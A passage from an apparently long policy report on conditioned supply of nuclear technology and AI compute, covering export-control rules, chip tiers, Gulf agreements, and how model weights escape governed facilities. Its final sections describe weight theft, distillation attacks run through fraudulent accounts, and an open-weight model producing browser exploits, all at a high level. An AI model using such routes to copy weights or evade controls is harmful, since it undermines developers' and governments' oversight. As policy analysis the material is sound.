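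Iran gave up the spent fuel but kept its enrichment program. Its plant at Natanz, publicly revealed in 2002, expanded while Bushehr's fuel arrived from abroad. Iranian officials argued that they could not trust foreign suppliers, and they had some grounds. In the 1970s Iran had lent about $1 billion to a French-based enrichment venture and taken a stake in it, but received no enriched uranium after the revolution. Russia's delay in 2007 was another example. Even so, a plant to supply one reactor that already had a fuel contract made little economic sense, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond what Bushehr could use.

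By 2026 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further, according to Shorouk News' *وكالة الطاقة الذرية*, an Egyptian news report from May. Inspectors had been unable to visit the country's main nuclear sites since the war of June 2025. Kazakhstan told the IAEA it was willing to store this uranium as part of a deal between Iran and the United States. Al Bayan reports that the existing fuel bank has no legal authority to hold highly enriched uranium, so the bank would not be enough for this.

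The Bushehr deal therefore achieved the narrower of two aims. The take-back agreement addressed the risk that Iran would extract plutonium for weapons from the reactor's spent fuel, but the dispute over Iran has mostly concerned enriched uranium. Russia supplied the fuel without asking Iran to limit enrichment in return.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

When the United States made its offer, North Korea already had a small reactor producing plutonium at Yongbyon, two larger reactors under construction, and a reprocessing plant nearby. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, after a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the site.

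The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors for North Korea, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors make it harder to produce plutonium for weapons secretly. North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two countries would also move towards normal relations.

They divided the exchange into stages:

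| Stage | North Korea's part | The other side's part |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Freeze the reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring | Begin oil deliveries and plan the new reactors |
| Large part of the first new reactor complete | Let the IAEA establish how much plutonium the country had made earlier | Deliver the reactor's key nuclear parts afterwards |
| First new reactor complete | Begin dismantling the old facilities and ship out the spent fuel | Continue with the second reactor |
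| Second new reactor complete | Finish dismantling | None |

The freeze held for eight years. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods remained in storage under their watch. The two larger reactors decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them. The freeze kept the country from making a great deal of plutonium.

The other parts of the deal went badly. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. An international consortium, funded mainly by South Korea and Japan, poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, only a year before the target date for completion. Meanwhile, North Korea had obtained centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

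In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

Critics say that North Korea cheated while collecting the benefits, and defenders reply that the United States fell years behind on its own promises. Both are right about the facts. They disagree about whether faster delivery would have stopped North Korea from pursuing enrichment, and nobody can establish whether it would have. The monitoring also had a clear gap, because inspectors watched the known plutonium sites but did not check compliance with a separate pledge against enrichment.

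### Whether peaceful help spreads weapons

Four cases cannot show how such offers work in general, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries and decades.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. In regressions that allowed for other influences such as security threats, countries with more agreements were later more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains scientists and builds up equipment, which lowers the expected cost of a bomb, and that even research reactors and training add to the risk.

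In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He defined sensitive assistance as help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. He found no such effect for ordinary civilian help.

Fuhrmann and Kroenig measured different kinds of help and different outcomes. Fuhrmann counted agreements, so a broad declaration that led to nothing could count as much as one that led to a reactor. Kroenig counted a small number of transfers that bear directly on making a bomb. Fuhrmann studied the decision to start a weapons programme, while Kroenig studied success in acquiring weapons. Civilian help could make a government more likely to try for a bomb without helping it much to build one.

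In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own technical assistance, most of which supports projects in areas such as medicine and farming. They found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mining to spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests that the type of help matters more than the amount.

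In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller used data from 1954 to 2000 and found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. He accepts that an energy programme adds technical ability, but argues that it also draws attention from foreign intelligence agencies and gives suppliers something to withhold. In the mid-1970s, for instance, the United States and Canada pressured South Korea through its civilian reactor projects, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant.

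Miller's finding does not directly contradict the others, because a country could sign many cooperation agreements or receive a research reactor, as India did, without either counting as an energy programme. Together, the studies are consistent with the rule that ordinary power reactors with imported fuel carry less risk than help with the fuel cycle.

The size of these effects is easy to misread because weapons programmes are rare. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Suppose help raised a country's yearly chance of starting a programme from 0.1% to 0.5%. The risk would be five times as high, but the chance of starting one within 20 years would still be only about 10%, up from about 2%. With so few cases, the results can also change depending on how researchers date the start of a programme. Mark Bell tested many published explanations in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*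 (2016) and found that few of them reliably predicted which countries would seek weapons.

Selection is an even harder problem. Imagine 100 countries, of which ten secretly want a bomb. All ten seek nuclear help because it would be useful for building one, and 30 of the others seek it for other reasons. If all 40 receive help and four of the ten later start weapons programmes, 10% of the countries with help will have started one, compared with none of the countries without it. Help would appear to cause weapons programmes even if all four countries would have started theirs anyway.

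This pattern could inflate Fuhrmann's result, and Brown and Kaplow's even more. Governments choose which projects to request from the IAEA, and one considering a bomb has a particular reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle. In Kroenig's data, suppliers of sensitive help often knew that the recipient wanted weapons. That help probably sped up some programmes, but the recipients were already unusual.

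Selection can also make nuclear help look safer than it is. Vendors and lenders prefer stable, friendly customers for power reactors, and suppliers may abandon a project if they suspect a weapons programme, so the countries that end up with reactors are those that were least likely to seek a bomb. Miller's result could therefore reflect how suppliers choose customers as well as the restraining effect of dependence. Researchers can adjust for wealth, alliances and military threats, but they cannot observe a government's private intentions.

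### How to design an offer of supply

A recipient has to believe that the supply will continue. In 1974 the United States, then the dominant seller of enrichment services, stopped signing new contracts because its plants were fully booked. Brazil's supplies became uncertain, and the next year it made a deal with West Germany that included enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American decision was commercial, but it made customers want their own plants. An AI developer that lost its place in a governed data centre to a more favoured customer would likewise want its own data centre.

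The supplier needs something left to withhold. Fuel suits this purpose because a reactor needs more of it every year or two, so the supplier can check compliance at each delivery. It has no such repeated chance with a completed reactor or a power line. Computing time is similar to fuel, and a government could release it in quarterly blocks.

A staged agreement works only if both sides can complete their stages. North Korea was to receive the most valuable benefit last, which should have kept it interested for years. As the reactors fell further behind schedule, the promise lost value while the freeze remained a sacrifice for North Korea. Smaller benefits that the United States could reliably deliver might have sustained the deal better than two reactors that depended on several governments' budgets.

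In a take-back arrangement, the supplier retrieves what remains after the recipient has used the benefit. Russia's arrangement at Bushehr works because spent fuel is a physical object that inspectors can count and a ship can carry away. The AI equivalent would cover the trained model, but a developer can copy the model's weights before handing it over.

Suppliers should also avoid help that teaches the step they want to prevent. A country can run a reactor on imported fuel for decades without learning how to build a centrifuge. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in centrifuge development and took designs back to Pakistan that later spread to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The UAE's agreement excludes centrifuge technology. In AI, it is harder to tell which help teaches the step suppliers want to prevent. Experts who help a start-up run its code on thousands of chips may teach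 it most of what it needs to train a larger model elsewhere, while help with guarding weights teaches much less about training.

Above all, the supplier has to state what it wants in return. The UAE accepted a specific ban on enrichment and has kept it. The fuel bank and the Bushehr contract offered fuel without requiring such a ban, and neither ended an enrichment programme.

### Objections to the comparison with AI

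Many researchers doubt that nuclear history can guide AI policy. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civilian and military use. A power reactor does not need weapons-grade uranium, so a supplier can provide fuel and forbid further enrichment. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent line, because a model that helps scientists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

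The line between civilian and weapons uses of uranium is real but less natural than it looks. By the calculation above, uranium at 4% has already had about three-quarters of the enrichment work that a weapon requires. Civilian research reactors also used highly enriched uranium for decades. Governments made the line clearer by changing the civilian technology. According to Jawerth, the IAEA has supported converting such reactors to low-enriched fuel, or returning the old fuel, in 21 countries.

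They might try something similar with AI by agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous and testing for them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In a separate series on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author discuss "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue until tests show a dangerous capability and must then take agreed precautions. These commitments would provide a threshold, but a much less certain one than uranium enrichment, which a laboratory can measure precisely. A test of an AI model may miss an ability that a skilled user later finds.

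AI is also useful to far more people than nuclear power is. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Restrictions on AI therefore sacrifice more benefits and affect more people, and there are too many users for inspectors to visit. Private companies also lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of 51 notable machine learning models from firms in 2023, compared with two from governments.

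AI's wide use matters less if the rules cover only the largest training runs, which need rare and conspicuous facilities. It may even help the side making the offer, because recipients value access to a technology that improves their whole economy. But it also makes independence more valuable, so a government that accepts foreign fuel for a few power stations might still refuse to let another country control the computing behind its banks, hospitals and army.

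AI Frontiers adds that AI has no input as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, but smugglers have moved them past export controls, China is developing its own, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. Nuclear suppliers did not have complete control either, since some countries bought from Khan, and an offer can work without a monopoly if it beats the recipient's other options. The commentary's stronger point is that those options will improve with time. The Saudi agreement shows how much a supplier may have to concede when a customer can go elsewhere.

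The same commentary argues that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Even a developer slightly behind the frontier has a valuable product. This weakens any bargain meant to keep AI away from a country altogether. It matters less for a bargain meant to improve security or give officials early warning, because even partial success at those would be useful.

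Hatz replies to such objections that the comparison can be useful even if the match is not close. Nuclear history provides terms for discussing rivalry between states, and it shows which plans failed and why. The review discusses, for example, the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries could likewise suspect a state of trying to preserve its dominance if it offers governed computing but keeps the most powerful facilities for itself.

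## Chips and cloud access offered to other countries

A government that wants more AI computing power can import chips or rent computing power abroad. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so they can attach conditions to both. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that they set these conditions through an agreement between states, loosely modelled on the one for nuclear technology.

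### Proposals for an agreement between states

Members of Chips for Peace would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent global catastrophes, and to sharing the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also commit to coordinating export controls and security rules so that no outsider could undercut the first two commitments.

Commitments to safety rules, export controls and shared benefits each cover a weakness in the others. If one country regulated alone, its AI companies might move to a country with looser rules, but export controls would keep that country short of chips. Export controls alone would push excluded countries to build their own chip industry or buy from China, so shared benefits give them a reason to join instead. Sharing powerful AI without safety rules would also spread its dangers.

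The benefits might include cheap access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help design these benefits from the start, because some of them think the IAEA's aid programmes delivered less than promised and because China offers technology with fewer conditions. He warns that a member could leave the agreement and keep the chips or weights it had received.

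An international body would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts and other members would check compliance, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks this would work best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that built its own models, or wanted to protect a national champion, would in effect be inspecting itself.

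Belfield (2024) suggests a narrower offer in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency found that it met agreed safeguards. The country would still pay for the chips. A country that failed could try again after improving its rules.

Belfield proposes building this up in four phases. Chip companies would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record every sale. Auditors would then check the records against the actual chips. Later chips would have built-in security features, such as a way to confirm their location. Members would wait until the last phase to withhold chips from countries that did not take part.

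He expects random audits to be enough, and a calculation supports this. Suppose a country's register lists 50,000 chips and smugglers have removed 1,000 of them. An inspector who checks 150 chips at random has a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ chance, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing. The inspector must be free to choose any chip, though, and the audit would not show how the remaining chips are used.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, covers a wider range of help. A country could share the resources needed to develop AI (such as chips), give access to finished models, or share revenue from AI. Only sharing development resources does much to help the recipient build its own models.

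| Proposal | What it offers | Who can receive it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Model access, reserved computing, local training, cash | Members, especially poorer ones | Safety regulation at home and support for export controls |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to buy advanced chips in bulk | Any country the agency approves | Compliance with international safeguards |
| Dennis and colleagues' options | Resources, model access or money | Mainly countries that would otherwise gain little | Depends on the donor's aim, which may be development or participation in an agreement |

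These offers all depend on what recipients must promise, which is far from settled. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals and found that the thresholds for regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. A country that accepted the highest threshold would give up control over a few very large projects, but the lowest would place a great deal of ordinary research under international rules, and the country would presumably want more in return.

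### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to putting a graduated offer of this kind into practice in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups.

Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy any number of chips there without a licence, after certifying that they would follow certain rules. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE, fell into a middle group.

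The bureau counted chips by *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800. Each middle-group country could import a total of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer there had four ways to get chips:

| Route | Limit, in H100s | What it required |
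|---|---|---|
| Small order | 1,700 a year per buyer | A certificate that the buyer was within the limit |
| Ordinary licence | A share of the country's 50,000 | A firm purchase order and a licence |
| Licence after government assurances | A share of up to 100,000 | A promise by the buyer's government to protect the chips |
| Trusted operator | 40,000 per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Strict security and an arrangement between the two governments |

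A cloud company based in Poland might buy 1,500 H100s directly from an exporter in 2025 without a licence, then apply for a licence to buy 20,000 more the next year. Officials would normally approve the order, but if other Polish buyers had already received licences for 35,000 chips, only 15,000 would remain.

The company now depends on its government. If Poland promises to protect the chips in line with US security interests, the United States can double Poland's allocation to 100,000, which leaves room for the company's order. The company benefits from the promise even though its own security has not changed.

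If it then wants 150,000 chips in late 2026, it has to become a trusted operator, or "validated end user". The limit for each trusted company at that time is 270,000 chips in any one country, and the company's chips no longer count towards Poland's allocation. The bureau set these limits to stay about a year behind the size of the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

The Polish company still could not train a model in Poland without permission if the rule's control on weights covered that model, nor could it store the model's weights there. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights or an equally capable model was already openly available. An American cloud company could store the same weights in its own data centre in Poland if the building met the security rules.

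The rule also limited where American companies put their chips. A trusted American operator had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25% in the middle group and no more than 7% in any single country there. If it owned a million H100s, it could install up to 70,000 in Poland, while the Polish company could have 320,000 by 2027.

A country within the cap of 50,000 chips could still have reached the rule's threshold for an advanced model, 10²⁶ operations. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s would complete that many operations in about 58 days. A buyer would have needed the country's whole allocation to do this, and officials could have added conditions to its licences.

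### What a trusted operator had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* listed the operators' duties. A data centre had to meet the security standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Rooms holding the main servers could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

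The operator had to keep advanced weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface. For 1 terabyte of weights, this applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet line.

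Other conditions concerned China. The operator could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries, and had to report nearly all investment from them. It also had to screen staff for past work with those countries' governments or armed forces. Twice a year, it had to tell the bureau how many advanced chips it had and where they were. If it broke the rules, it could lose its status and its access to more chips.

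These conditions protected the chips and also tied the operator to American suppliers. A company that had removed all its Huawei equipment to qualify would find it slow and expensive to switch back, so joining made its alternative to American suppliers worse.

### Why the United States withdrew the rule

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Days before, the bureau said it would not enforce the rule and promised to rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Officials in the new administration said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The software company Oracle wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with its products.

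Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, agreed with some of this. They thought Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU, including Poland, belonged in the top group, and that India would soon reach its cap. They also saw little security value in the 7% limit, given the other safeguards. The rule let middle-group countries such as Poland earn more chips but, as they noted, never described how one could join the top group.

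They nevertheless wanted to repair the tiers. They argued that if the United States removed most controls, smuggling to China would continue and much of the AI industry would move to countries with generous subsidies and different interests. They also wanted to cut the small-order limit to about 300 H100s, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and use the exemption for each. Under the original limit, 30 shell companies could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year, more than a country's three-year allocation.

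The other option was to negotiate with each country separately, using chips to win concessions on trade, defence or energy. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubted that officials could manage dozens of such deals. The Biden administration had spent months helping to arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the UAE, but never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government.

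They predicted that if the United States controlled exports to one set of countries, smugglers would move to others, perhaps in Latin America. In November 2026 the United States added Brazil to the countries that need a licence, citing the risk of diversion. Smuggling was clearly still a problem after the rule ended. Nobody knows whether the rule's tiers would have solved it, because they were never put into practice.

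### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration first made individual deals. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing. The UAE promised to prevent chips from reaching China and to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. The investment promise had nothing to do with safety or security, and it meant that a country could now get chips in return for investing in the United States.

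Permission to buy came later and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips or their equivalent if they met security and reporting requirements.

Even fewer chips were known to have arrived. That same month, Microsoft said it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, under licences from the Biden administration. It also had new licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. By the American government's measure, one H100 equals a little over three A100s, so the chips already there were equal to about 7,000 H100s, while a 5-gigawatt campus could power about 7 million by IFP's figures.

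In July 2026 the UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, a group of trusted partners in US export law (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*). Hawkins (2026) said in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the change prepared the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE could at most have doubled its allocation, and only trusted operators could have exceeded that limit.

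The UAE kept only part of this status. In November the United States imposed a new licence requirement on advanced chips for the UAE, unless everyone involved in the sale has prior approval, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exception still favours the companies at the centre of the Gulf agreements, if they have that approval, but an ordinary Emirati start-up gained much less.

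### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies can propose a complete package for a foreign customer, including chips, data storage, models, security measures and software for particular uses such as health care. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

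Unlike Chips for Peace, the order does not require buyers to regulate frontier AI at home. Its main aims are to sell American technology and reduce reliance on rivals' products. The programme could make an American offer cheaper than a Chinese one, and officials could attach stricter conditions in exchange for the lower price, but the order does not require them to.

The order also doesn't supply any chips. A consortium still has to find a customer, arrange financing and obtain any export licence it needs, so when officials announce a package, the sale may be years away.

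### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the replacement for the Diffusion Rule, came 18 months after the bureau promised it and took effect on 19 November. It formally ended the old rule, including its country tiers, trusted-operator scheme and control on model weights.

About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those five countries, recipients that are based in the United States or have an American parent company are exempt. They must still report monthly, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

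A company's nationality now matters more than its security when it brings chips into Malaysia. An American company can bring chips to its data centre there without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one even if its building is better protected. There are no published conditions the Malaysian company could meet to get the same treatment.

The rule relies on penalties more than rewards. Under it, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. A country that cooperates avoids those penalties but cannot earn a larger allocation.

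The new rule also covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million in total processing performance (about 760 H100s). The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres.

This limit is low by the standards of frontier firms, but an efficient developer could do a lot within it. For example, 760 chips like those DeepSeek used could complete the final training run for its V3 model in about five months. A company might also exceed the limit by renting from several unconnected suppliers, although the suppliers' checks on customers should make this harder.

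### Chips or remote access

Remote access is easier for a supplier to withdraw. A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, and a government can order it to do so. Under the November rule, data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

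An exported chip keeps working after relations break down. The supplier can refuse repairs and replacements, but how much that matters depends on what the recipient wants. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile advanced chips, because new ones soon make them uncompetitive. The Diffusion Rule's limits for trusted operators, which followed the expected growth of frontier clusters, rose eightfold from early 2025 to 2027. An operator cut off at 40,000 H100s in early 2025 would have had an eighth of the 2027 limit.

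That would ruin a company trying to build the best models, but a ministry that uses its chips to translate documents could carry on for years.

American companies can also own and run machines in the recipient's country. They can lock out a user remotely, but the local government controls the police and could seize the building. The conditions for trusted operators therefore required a plan to prevent seizure of the chips. The built-in security features Belfield discusses might eventually let a supplier disable chips from a distance. O'Keefe considers such features more speculative, and a buyer that knew about them would value the chips less.

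For a country with modest needs, remote access is often cheaper than owning chips. If owning an H100 costs about $1.35 an hour (IFP's figure) and renting one in the cloud costs a hypothetical $2.50, owning saves money only if the chip is busy more than 54% of the time. A government service used mainly during office hours might not reach that level.

Even so, many governments want the hardware in their own country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give two reasons: some laws require companies to keep data within a country, and users far from the machine experience delays. A local data centre also brings construction work and gives engineers experience running large clusters. Above all, it offers some protection from a foreign decision to cut off access. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after new EU sanctions.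 Microsoft restored them within days, but only after Nayara had gone to court.

The Diffusion Rule encouraged remote access by placing no new limits on it for ordinary users. Anyone in Poland could have used the most advanced American models over the internet, even though a Polish company could not have stored the models' weights there. A country could therefore have received most of the everyday benefits of AI while depending entirely on foreign companies to keep the service running.

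### China and other suppliers

A country that dislikes American terms can try to buy from China instead, but for large orders this has been a weak alternative. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment, and Chinese buyers want most of what they make. In 2024 Belfield thought an independent Chinese supply chain was years, if not decades, away. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described Chinese competition in cloud services as "latent but real" and expected it to grow if the United States restricted its companies too much.

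The United States has also made it riskier to use Huawei's chips instead of American ones. When it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate American export controls. Later that month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project based on Huawei's chips, and her office retracted the remarks a day later.

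China competes more easily in models than in chips. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish weights that anyone can download, so a country does not need an American company's permission to use a capable model. This makes subsidised access to American models less valuable as a reward, but it may make chips more valuable because the country still needs hardware to run the Chinese model.

The sellers do not always act together either. If Japan and the Netherlands thought American terms were unfair, they could relax their own controls on chipmaking equipment for China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy regard this as the worst outcome of an attempt to restrict everyone, because it would help China catch up, which would give every other buyer a better alternative.

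A bigger problem for the proposals of O'Keefe and Belfield is that most countries can already buy American chips without promising anything about AI safety, so the United States cannot offer them permission to buy in exchange for such promises. The Diffusion Rule made permission necessary by requiring licences worldwide, and its critics objected to this requirement. To get such promises now, the United States would have to take away access that many countries have, or offer something extra, such as cheap loans or priority for scarce chips.

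Even China has gained some access. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began case-by-case review of licences to export chips to China, up to a performance limit that includes Nvidia's H200. For each chip, exporters may send China at most half the volume they sell in the United States, and buyers must show adequate security. This ties volume to security as the Diffusion Rule did, but for a country that had been in the most restricted group.

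### Dependence and sovereignty

Belfield admits that his agreement could look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a few countries deciding who may have a powerful technology. He expects states such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE to resent limits on their imports. He replies that export controls already affect the whole world, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to join.

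This reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A country that can import chips freely would lose something by joining a system that requires inspections. The reply still holds for countries that need licences, provided the standards are clear and the agency does not simply follow American policy. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company has no such standards to meet.

Recipients also risk building their economies around technology that a foreign government can withhold. The UAE's terms changed from a middle-group cap to trusted status to a new licence requirement in less than two years. O'Keefe proposes letting recipients help write the rules and creating procedures that restrain the strongest members. American officials would then have to accept limits on their own export decisions, which none of the arrangements since 2025 has required.

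A country can reduce the risk without rejecting the offer. It might rent frontier models from American companies for ordinary business, and run an openly available model on its own chips for the army, hospitals and tax office. The local system would be less capable, but it could keep running during a dispute with the supplier. The supplier would have less leverage, though more countries might be willing to sign.

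## How copying weakens the bargain, and what can be done about it

A country that runs a published model on its own chips can keep using it after a dispute with its supplier. A developer that trains a model in a governed facility and takes the weights away is just as hard to cut off from that model.

### Reactor fuel and model weights

In its case against the nuclear comparison, AI Frontiers contrasts a reactor, which needs a continuing supply of fuel, with a model, which does not use up its weights by running. Nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a limited number of places, whereas people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, and companies often profit from spreading their models widely.

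*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead compares AI chips to uranium. It argues that governments should track the chips and guard the weights of the most advanced models as secrets. Chips are physical and scarce like uranium, but they keep working for years after delivery, so computing time is still the closer match to fuel.

A copied model loses value as newer ones appear, and it still needs chips to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can improve a model's answers by using more compute while it runs, so someone with few chips may get worse results from the same weights. These limits hold back a company with millions of users far more than a thief with one harmful purpose.

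### Four ways out of a governed facility

Weights, or the abilities they give a model, can leave by authorised export, theft, open release or distillation.

*Authorised export* is the most ordinary of these. For instance, a start-up with an AI Factory grant can take its weights to a commercial cloud. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted this route for the most advanced models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule's narrow interfaces were meant to stop even rogue employees with access to the machines from taking the weights. The United States never enforced the rule, and whether a developer may take its weights out of a governed facility now depends mainly on its contract.

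*Theft* leaves less public evidence, partly because a victim may not notice that someone has copied a file, or may prefer not to say so. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to a deliberately large group of approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI data centres, though not its weights. Both cases involved people with authorised access rather than intruders, and a facility would have to screen and watch such people even if its outer defences were excellent.

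In an *open release*, the developer publishes the model's weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. On an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0, with overlapping margins of error. Published models can also do dangerous work. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

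In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the other model's abilities without using its weights. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told US lawmakers that people linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026.

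The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training costs misleading because they exclude the cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models. Some details are inconsistent. The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The accusations also come from a competitor of the accused companies and a government trying to hold those companies back, though the two accounts broadly agree.

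### How fast an advantage wears off

Even if nobody copies anything, developers outside the facility will eventually need less compute to match what it can do today. Suppose the facility offers R times as much compute as a developer could get elsewhere, and the compute needed for any given ability falls g-fold each year. The most demanding model that the facility can train today needs R times the outside supply. After t years, an equally able model needs only R / gᵗ times the outside supply. Developers outside can train it once that ratio falls to one, which happens after

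t = ln R / ln g years.

This assumes that the outside supply stays fixed and that everyone learns of better methods at once.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3, based on 2024 research by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, also based on a 2024 study. Both may rest on the same research, so 6 is better treated as the upper end of the uncertainty around 3 than as a separate estimate.

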